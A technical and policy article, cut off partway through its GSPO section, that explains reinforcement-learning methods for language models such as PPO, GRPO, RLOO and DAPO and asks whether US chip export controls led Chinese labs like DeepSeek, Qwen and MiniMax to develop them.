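# Compute-saving reinforcement learning from Chinese AI labs, and whether chip export controls caused it

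## How reinforcement learning uses compute, and what the chip controls restrict

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, increasingly through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both stages use compute, the processing done by thousands of specialised AI chips running for weeks or months.

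Since 2024 several Chinese companies have published methods that reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning. They include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), MiniMax, and the Qwen team at the e-commerce group Alibaba. Over the same years the US government limited the chips that Chinese companies may buy, and many commentators think the scarcity forced the Chinese labs to become efficient. If they are right, the controls have partly worked against their own purpose. Whether they are right depends on what each method saves and how scarce compute was for the people who devised it.

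### One step of reinforcement learning

When a model learns to solve mathematics problems through RL, the training software draws a batch of questions and the model writes answers to them. In RL terms, the model is the policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2026), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write it as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the question plus everything the model has written so far, $a_t$ is the next token, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. One complete answer is a rollout. Because the software picks each token at random according to these probabilities, the same question yields different rollouts, some right and some wrong, and training uses the difference between them to adjust $\theta$.

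Each response then receives a score, called the reward. A program can score math by comparing the final answer with the known one and returning 1 or 0, and it can score code by running tests. This doesn't work for qualities such as helpfulness or humor, so developers usually train a separate reward model on human preferences to score those.

The raw reward is a poor guide to how much the policy should change. If the policy already solves a question nine times in ten, one more correct answer carries little information, whereas a correct answer to a question it solves one time in ten carries a lot. RL algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout or token did than expected. In the easy case a correct answer has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9; in the hard case a correct answer has an advantage of 0.9. The basic update then raises or lowers the log-probability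 of every token in proportion to its advantage $A_t$:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Subtracting the expected score removes much of the noise from the update without changing its average direction, so a reliable step needs fewer rollouts.

Traditionally, the expected score comes from a critic, a second model that reads the text so far and predicts the final reward. A critic can also divide the credit within an answer. If it predicts a score of 0.4 before a certain line of a proof and 0.7 after it, that line's tokens get a credit of 0.3, even though the reward arrives only at the end. But the critic is another model to store and train, and it is often as large as the policy. DeepSeek's 2024 algorithm GRPO does not use a critic.

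There is a further difficulty. A rollout is on-policy data only for the version of the policy that wrote it. As soon as the software has made one update the policy has moved, and the old rollouts are slightly out of date. Throwing them away after a single small update would waste most of the work of generating them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, makes several updates from one batch. It corrects for the mismatch with the importance ratio, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it:

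$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The correction becomes unreliable when the two policies drift far apart, because a few tokens with very large ratios can then dominate the whole update. So PPO limits how far any token can profit from moving. Its clipped objective is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

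where clip holds the ratio inside a band around 1 and $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the token has an advantage of +0.5. As updates raise the probability to 0.12, the ratio climbs to 1.2 and the token's contribution grows from 0.5 to 0.6. Past that point the contribution stays at 0.6, so the update has no reason to push further. With an advantage of −0.5 the incentive to lower the probability runs out at 0.08. The minimum in the formula covers the remaining case: if an earlier update has pushed this bad token up to 0.13 by mistake, the unclipped term applies and the gradient still pulls it back down.

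Many developers add a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. Srivastava and Aggarwal explain that it guards against the policy degenerating into gibberish to exploit flaws in the reward. The penalty requires a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.

### Where the compute goes

Generation is slow because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the model that cannot begin until the previous token exists. At 50 tokens a second, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 200 seconds however many chips are available. The software keeps intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. The cache grows with the length of the answer and limits how many answers a chip can write at once. Each step moves a lot of data but does relatively little arithmetic with it, so the speed of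 a chip's memory usually limits how fast it generates text.

During the update, the answer is already complete, so the software can feed all 10,000 tokens through the model in parallel (the forward pass). It then runs the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. Together, the two passes take roughly three times as many arithmetic operations as the forward pass alone, so the update takes more operations than generation. But generation can easily take more GPU-hours (one AI chip used for one hour) because it leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. A percentage saving is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether it refers to operations or GPU-hours.

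Scoring takes almost no compute when a short program checks a number. It takes much more when a large model does the scoring, or when software must run code or operate a simulated computer to test an answer. The share of time spent on each stage therefore varies from run to run. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* that rollout time varies with the length of the answer and the interaction with outside environments, while updates need a lot of memory and communication between chips.

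Reinforcement learning on a large model requires a lot of memory as well as arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which fill about 1.34 terabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 17 chips just to store one copy of the model. A copy in training needs several times more memory, because the software must also store a gradient for each parameter and, with the usual optimizers, two running averages. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but all the parameters must still be held in memory. A full PPO setup holds the policy being trained, the frozen reference copy, the critic with its own training state, often a second copy of the policy that generates rollouts, and sometimes a reward model.

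Some compute goes to waste. In the simplest setup, the model update waits until every rollout in the batch has finished, so one 30,000-token answer can hold up hundreds of chips that finished theirs at 3,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues write that this synchronous training leaves chips idle behind long rollouts, while asynchronous training keeps them busy but updates the model using rollouts from an outdated policy. They also note that an RL run may continue without reliably improving the model. A run that collapses halfway has still used its GPU-hours, so a method that only makes training more stable can also save compute.

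### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the chip controls. According to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them. That rule tested both a chip's computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept most of the H100's arithmetic speed but had links less than half as fast. On 17 October 2023 BIS issued further rules that dropped the link-speed test, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia's next compliant chip, the H20, had only about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, though its memory was slightly larger and faster. In RL, an H20 is therefore respectable at generating answers but poor at updating the model. By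 September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, US rules barred the sale to China of the H100, the older A100 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell family, and allowed the H20 and the more powerful H200 case by case.

Until very recently, Chinese firms could rent advanced chips in Malaysia that they could not buy at home. The October 2023 rules also prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that they did not expressly mention computing sold as a service. Earlier BIS guidance, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes, had placed the supply of computing capacity outside the export regulations. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025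 would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is intended to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so scores near 15,800, which makes the threshold equivalent to roughly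 760 H100s, a very small cluster for AI training. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer has US headquarters.

BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules covered renting chips all along. Whether or not that is legally correct, companies did not act as if renting was covered, and Chinese labs could in practice still rent chips when they developed their RL methods of 2024 and 2025.

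### How Chinese labs obtain compute

Estimates of China's total supply vary considerably and are usually given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 2.8 million, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated 4.6 million for 2026 and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

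Since 2022 the United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is higher by number of chips, at 18%, because it depends on weaker chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives an older figure of 15% for China, which is not directly comparable because its dataset covered only 10–20% of world capacity and sorted machines by location rather than by user.

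Chinese labs get chips from several sources, of which domestic chipmakers are the fastest-growing. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, or 28% of all units shipped, against 34% for Nvidia, according to figures from market researcher IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% and Cambricon 5%. Many of the domestic chips run finished models rather than train new ones.

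Nvidia still sells some chips to China legally, but its shipments there fell 44% in a year, to 678,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to IDC, whose count may include some smuggled chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large chip reserves, the Hindustan Times reported. Beijing is also restricting legal sales, and has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to favour Chinese chipmakers.

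Overseas rental supplies about a fifth of the total. The Institute for Progress puts it at nearly a quarter, and ChinaTalk lowered its own estimate from more than a third in April to roughly a fifth in November. But rented chips are newer and in larger clusters than most domestic ones. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rental supplies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of the compute that can train the most advanced models, or a third of it. Three data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

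Smuggling is the hardest channel to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's compute. The low end rests on indictments and press investigations. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips make up a fifth of the 2026 supply, which works out at around 900,000. The two estimates are compatible if total compute has grown faster than smuggled compute. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026), a report for the non-profit C4ADS, traces smuggling routes through Chinese university purchases, transshipment in Southeast Asia, and a network of companies behind a $4.6 billion chip importer. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of training on Blackwell chips in six leading models from four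 Chinese labs, which could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

Some labs can use these channels more easily than others. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot also relies heavily on overseas data centres, whereas DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) have worked with Huawei on systems that use its chips. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei hardware, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Smaller labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also lack the profits that let Alibaba or ByteDance stockpile chips. Any argument about where a particular method came from therefore has to consider the chips available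 to the lab that developed it, rather than to Chinese labs as a whole.

### Four questions for each method

The claim that the controls produced the efficiency gains needs testing one method at a time, with the same questions each time:

- What does the method save, and in which unit? It may cut arithmetic operations, GPU-hours, memory, or the number of rollouts a run needs. A large factor on one stage also shrinks when spread over the whole: if generation takes half the time of a step, doubling its speed saves a quarter.
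- Who had the idea first, and when? Export controls cannot explain an invention that predates October 2022 or that came from a well-supplied lab elsewhere, though they might still explain why a Chinese lab was the one to develop it at scale.
- Were its authors short of compute at the time, and of the kind of compute that the method saves? A shortage of fast links between chips, for instance, gives no particular reason to economise on memory.
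- Who uses it now? When US labs adopt a published method, their much larger stock of chips goes further too, and the relative gap may not change at all.

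## GRPO: DeepSeek removes the critic

In February 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model for solving mathematics problems, along with a new RL algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO keeps most of PPO but drops the critic. Instead, the training software judges whether an answer was better than expected by comparing it with several other answers the same model wrote to the same question. DeepSeek used GRPO again for R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, and many developers inside and outside China now train with it.

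### From PPO to GRPO

GRPO changes how the software computes the advantage. In PPO, the critic predicts the final reward after every token, and the software looks at how the prediction moves. Suppose an answer has $T$ tokens and a single reward $R$ at the end. If $V(s_t)$ is the prediction before token $t$, the token's immediate credit is

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and for the last token the true reward $R$ takes the place of $V(s_{t+1})$. PPO usually adds up the credits of a token and its successors by a formula called Generalized Advantage Estimation:

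$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the later credits count. At a common value of 0.95, the true reward has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, for a token 100 places before the end, so nearly all tokens in a long answer depend on the critic's predictions. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel out and the formula simplifies to $A_t = R - V(s_t)$.

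Two simplifications lead from there to GRPO. The first is to keep $\lambda = 1$, so that the true reward reaches every token in full. The second is to replace $V(s_t)$, which differs from token to token, with one number for the whole answer: the reward that the policy can expect on this question before it has written anything. Estimating that number takes no second model. The policy answers the question $G$ times, and the software averages the rewards. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, also divide by the standard deviation of the group, so the advantage of answer $i$ is

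$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of the answer gets this same advantage. The full objective is

$$J(\theta) = L(\theta) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is PPO's clipped objective with $\hat{A}_i$ in place of $A_t$, averaged first over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty $D_{\text{KL}}$ for diverging from the reference model. Qwen and MiniMax later changed how $L(\theta)$ handles the importance ratio.

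Shao and colleagues dropped the critic not only because of its size but also because it is hard to train. The only reward comes after the last token, but the critic has to make a prediction at every token. DeepSeek-AI (2025) added in *DeepSeek-R1* that the problem gets worse in long chains of reasoning. A model that checks its own work may later contradict what it wrote early on, so the early text is a poor basis for predicting the result. GRPO also keeps the penalty for straying from the reference model as a separate term, whereas PPO usually applies it at each token as part of the reward. Shao and colleagues did this to keep the calculation of the advantage simple. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO's per-token penalties also add up over a long answer and may discourage the model from writing one.

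### What a group teaches

Suppose the policy answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. The update makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the others less likely.

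Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a lot of weight. When rewards are only 0 or 1 and a fraction $p$ of the group's answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. That is 3.9 for one correct answer among 16 and 7.9 for one among 64.

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it.) The group teaches the model nothing about the question, and the compute spent on generating its answers is wasted. How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the question and the size of the group:

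| Chance that the policy solves the question | Group of 4 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | below 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 90% (or 10%) | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% (or 1%) | 96% | 85% | 53% |

The last three columns show the chance that all answers in the group get the same reward. Questions the model answers correctly about 50% of the time are the most productive, and very hard or very easy ones need large groups or have to be filtered out.

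GRPO also loses the critic's ability to credit parts of an answer separately. If a right answer contains a useless detour, the update reinforces the detour too. Shao and colleagues describe a variant in which a separate model scores each reasoning step, but this brings back a large model used only to judge partial answers.

### Memory saved, samples spent

The critic is one of the two models that PPO trains, so it takes up several times as much memory as a frozen model of the same size. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that for a model of 7 billion parameters, the critic and its training data took up 46% of GPU memory, against 4% for the reward model. A critic the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 5.4 terabytes for its parameters, gradients and two running averages, even at two bytes per number, which would fill about 67 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

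Software can reduce the memory problem, but it makes training slower. DeepSeek's system for R1 moves each model off the chips to ordinary memory or disk when its phase of the step ends. Li and colleagues could train a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on 80-gigabyte chips only by using this kind of offloading, which slowed training.

Removing the critic also saves computation, which can be roughly counted in forward passes over the finished answers. Updating the policy takes about as much computation as three passes, and running the answers through the reference model takes one. A critic adds one pass for its predictions and the equivalent of three for its own update, so it doubles the computation for everything except generation and scoring. If generation takes 40% of the GPU-hours in a run without a critic, adding one makes the run take 1.6 times as many GPU-hours. If generation takes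 80%, the factor is only 1.2. Li and colleagues measured a factor of 1.6 for their own critic-free method on Llama-2-7B, which handles at most 4,096 tokens of text. Generation usually takes a larger share in reasoning models, whose answers run to tens of thousands of tokens, so the saving should be smaller.

PPO can learn from a single answer to each question, while GRPO needs a group of answers, 64 per question in DeepSeekMath and 16 in R1. This doesn't have to mean more answers in total. Each training step of R1 used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and PPO could have used the same number of answers to cover 512 different questions. The main drawbacks of using groups are that GRPO covers fewer questions per step and wastes the groups whose answers all get the same reward.

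Large groups may be less necessary than these numbers suggest. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) derived a mathematical model of GRPO training in which group size affects only the noise in the reward curve, not its average course. They trained three models with two group sizes, and the average curves nearly coincided. However, they used simple school problems, for which even a small group usually contains some right answers. With very hard questions, a small group will often contain none.

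### How GRPO performs against PPO

DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath with GRPO on about 144,000 English math questions, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, close to GPT-4's 52.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it rose from 82.9% to 88.2%. The model also improved on CMATH, a Chinese test, from 84.6% to 88.8%, although RL used no Chinese questions. These gains are relative to the same model before RL, so they show that RL with GRPO works but not that it works better than PPO.

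*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, but came close to GRPO with $\lambda$ at 1.0. This fits the formula for the advantage, under which most tokens learn from the critic's guesses at 0.95 and from the true reward at 1.0.

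Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) had found the same pattern in *Back to Basics*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to give helpful and harmless answers. The reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0. The two experiments suggest that a well-tuned PPO learns about as well as GRPO, at least on tasks of this length. GRPO's advantage is that it uses less compute per step and doesn't need trial runs to find the right $\lambda$.

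### The cost of R1

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models on top of DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to the base model, using programs to check the results and no human-written examples of reasoning. The run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit later raised to 65,536. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added example answers, fine-tuning and further RL stages to make the output more readable and more useful outside mathematics and code.

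Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, or 41,000 GPU-hours. Generating data for the fine-tuning took another 5,000. The total is 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Each answer in the R1-Zero run took an average of a little over a minute of one chip's time, including the training on it.

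The $294,000 leaves out most of the cost of building R1, including the base model. Ghosh and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL run at 3.75% of the compute for pre-training, which implies about 2.7 million H800 GPU-hours for the base model, or $5.3 million at the same price per GPU-hour. The figure also leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments on A100 chips with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's cost table has no line for failed runs, staff or the people who checked and rewrote training examples.

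These figures also suggest that GRPO saved DeepSeek little compute. If the two RL runs would have used 1.2 to 1.6 times as many GPU-hours with a critic, GRPO saved between 28,000 and 85,000 GPU-hours, or 1% to 3% of what pre-training used. R1 was cheap to train largely because its RL stage was small. RL has since become a much larger part of training (Ghosh and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models), so the same percentage saving would now free up far more chips.

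DeepSeek also loosened PPO's clipping, which GRPO had kept. In the first RL stage of R1, it set the clipping limit $\varepsilon$ to 10, where PPO commonly uses 0.2, because a low limit cut off the learning signal from many tokens. With $\varepsilon$ at 10, a token's probability can rise to eleven times its old value before the limit applies, so in practice GRPO had come close to REINFORCE, a much older algorithm than PPO.

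### Older methods without a critic

That algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams of Northeastern University developed in the late 1980s. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) covers the case of a single reward at the end of a sequence of actions. The update is the basic one from the previous section, with $R - b$ as the advantage of every token, where $b$ is a baseline, a number to compare the reward with. Williams proved that for immediate rewards, the average update points in a direction that improves the expected reward, with any baseline that does not depend on the action just taken. His analysis gave no rule for choosing among baselines, though he mentioned a running average of past rewards as one option.

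Much of the later work improves the choice of $b$. The table shows what the main methods use. For the two that compare answers within a group, it also shows what the one right answer in the example above, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, would receive.

| Method | Baseline | Advantage of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (2017) | A critic's prediction at each token | Depends on the critic |
| ReMax (2023) | Reward of one extra answer, made by always taking the likeliest token | Depends on the extra answer |
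| RLOO (2024) | Mean reward of the other answers in the group | 1.00 |
| GRPO (2024) | Mean reward of the whole group, then division by the standard deviation | 1.73 |

RLOO stands for "REINFORCE leave-one-out". Ahmadian and colleagues, most of them at the Canadian company Cohere and its research lab, applied it to language models in February 2024, the month in which DeepSeek published GRPO. They credited the estimator itself to Wouter Kool and colleagues, who had proposed it in 2019. It is almost the same as GRPO's comparison:

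$$R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i - \text{mean}(R))$$

Leaving an answer's own reward out of the group average meets Williams's condition exactly, but it only multiplies every advantage by a constant, which is 4/3 in a group of four. Unlike RLOO, GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and uses PPO's importance ratio with clipping. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly presents GRPO right after REINFORCE and RLOO.

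Ahmadian and colleagues also explained why such simple methods work for language models, although researchers had long considered REINFORCE too noisy for tasks with many possible actions. A pre-trained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible next tokens, so its updates vary much less than those of a system that starts from random behaviour. Ahmadian's team found that PPO's clipping took effect in fewer than 5% of cases and that removing it did no harm. In their chat and summarisation tests, plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer.

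The idea is decades older than the export controls, so they can't have been its source. The history also weakens the case that the controls led labs to adopt it. The controls did affect Li and colleagues, who ran ReMax on A800s, a version of the A100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China, and who wrote that PPO was impractical with limited computing resources. But the A800 has as much memory as the ordinary 80-gigabyte A100, and dropping the critic most directly saves memory. Cohere, which faced no export restrictions, gave PPO's computational demands as a main reason for RLOO. Any lab with a large model and a finite number of chips had a motive to drop the critic. A shortage may have strengthened that motive for DeepSeek, which went on to use the method at a scale that nobody had documented before.

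### When a critic still pays

ByteDance, which has far more chips than DeepSeek, went back to the critic a year later. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added seven techniques to PPO, mostly to make the critic's predictions more accurate and to balance exploration. Starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, they reported the best AIME 2024 results yet for that model, ahead of both GRPO and DAPO, ByteDance and Tsinghua University's refinement of GRPO. So a critic can be worth having for long mathematical reasoning if developers put enough work into it. The critic's accuracy remains the weak point. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique with no new training runs, questions how faithfully a critic can judge unfinished symbolic reasoning and how well it generalizes to unfamiliar problems.

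A critic should be more useful in long agent tasks, where a model takes many actions, such as searching the web or running programs, before it gets a reward. Each rollout is slow and takes a lot of compute, which makes large groups unattractive, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which of a hundred actions was the mistake. In *PVPO*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's cloud division argue that GRPO suits search agents poorly because it needs many rollouts to get a stable estimate when successes are rare.

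Their remedy, however, is a baseline that needs less compute and no critic. Before training, a fixed reference model answers each question several times, and its average reward becomes the baseline. The software refreshes this baseline every 500 steps. If the reference model averaged 0.25 and all the policy's answers are now right, each gets an advantage of +0.75, where GRPO would give zero. Feng and colleagues also remove questions that the reference model always gets right. For questions it always gets wrong, they ask a larger model and add its successful answers to the group. Their search agents trained with only five rollouts per question. The method saves samples, but it needs rollouts before training and, for the hardest questions, a larger model.

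Evidence from outside language models is mixed. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with critic-free methods on five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated animal run. PPO clearly won on every task except the pole, the simplest. GRPO did no better than subtracting a plain average. *Group Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite with a related method that computes a separate group average for each time step. With 128 simulations running in parallel, this method scored 2,774 on the running task, against 1,517 for PPO.

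The two studies conflict less than they seem to. De Oliveira and colleagues used groups of eight and a single average for the whole episode. Chen and colleagues found that PPO was ahead on the running task when they used only four simulations (1,346 against 1,032), and that larger groups needed more simulated steps in total to reach a given score. A group average can replace a critic when it is practical to take many samples. Simulating a pole on a cart takes almost no time, whereas an agent may need an hour to repair a piece of software. The result for control tasks therefore suggests that critics, or other ways of judging partial progress, will matter more as language models take on longer work. This is still an inference, because neither study trained a language model.

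### Use in the United States

Several US developers have documented their use of GRPO. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, replaced PPO with GRPO in early 2025 for version 3.1 of its Tülu model and reported better results. Nvidia used GRPO to train its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models the same year. Ghosh and colleagues, mostly at the software company Nutanix in San José, call GRPO a standard tool for improving reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their training to show whether they use GRPO. They could have dropped the critic without DeepSeek's paper, since the critic-free methods REINFORCE, ReMax and RLOO were all public by the time GRPO appeared or within weeks of it.

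## GSPO and CISPO: Qwen and MiniMax repair the update rule

GRPO removed the critic from PPO but kept the importance ratio and its clipping. In 2025 three Chinese groups found that these cause problems when answers are thousands of tokens long, and each published a fix. ByteDance released DAPO in March, MiniMax released CISPO in June, and Alibaba's Qwen team released GSPO in July. All three keep GRPO's method of comparing answers within a group. They save compute indirectly, because fewer runs fail and the model learns more from each batch.

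### DAPO, the baseline

When ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, plain GRPO reached only 30% on AIME 2024, far below the 47% that DeepSeek had reached with the same model. Four changes raised the score to 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had needed. *DAPO* (2025) describes them:

- A higher upper clipping limit, 1.28 instead of 1.2. At 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it hits the limit, while a token at 0.9 meets no limit at all, since 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1. Clipping therefore mostly held back rare tokens, and the model's answers soon became nearly identical.
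- Equal weight for every token. GRPO averages over each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer.
- A penalty that grows gradually near the length limit. A flat penalty for cut-off answers had also punished sound reasoning that merely ran long.
- Dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and generates new ones until the batch is full.

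Dynamic sampling added the most, 8 points. It also generates more answers per step, so halving the steps doesn't halve the GPU-hours. DAPO still computes and clips a ratio for each token, and GSPO and CISPO change that calculation.

### Why token-by-token ratios become noisy

An importance ratio corrects an average over many samples. Suppose the old policy gave a certain token a probability of 0.10 and the updated policy gives it 0.15. The token's ratio is 1.5, and the ratio for all other tokens together is 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94. If the old policy had drawn many tokens at this point, their ratios would average about 1 (0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.94). But an answer contains only one token at each position, so the update uses either 1.5 or something near 0.94. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced GSPO, argues that GRPO's ratios therefore correct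 nothing and only add noise, which builds up over a long answer.

Zheng and colleagues argue that clipping makes the noise worse because it limits each token's weight in only one direction. In a right answer, GRPO weights each token by a number between 0 and the upper limit. In a wrong answer, the weights start at the lower limit and have no maximum, so a few tokens can dominate the update. Zheng and colleagues saw models collapse during training, often permanently. Going back to an earlier checkpoint, retuning the clipping limits and changing the questions did not help.

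The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a router in each layer picks a few sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model in many of the tests below, picks 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 choices per token (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning*). The Qwen team found that roughly 10% of the active experts change after a single update. The importance ratio then compares probabilities from two partly different networks, so it can jump even when the parameters have barely changed.

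Rounding adds to the problem. Labs usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two do the same sums slightly differently. A tiny difference can flip the router's choice between two experts with similar scores. In a later Qwen paper, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the ratio into these two sources of error:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

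Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy as the generation software computes it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same policy as the training software computes it. The first factor measures the mismatch between the two programs, and the second measures how far the policy has changed since it generated the answer.

### GSPO: one ratio per answer

The reward belongs to the whole answer, so GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) uses one ratio for the whole answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens with token ratios $r_1, \dots, r_T$, it takes the geometric mean:

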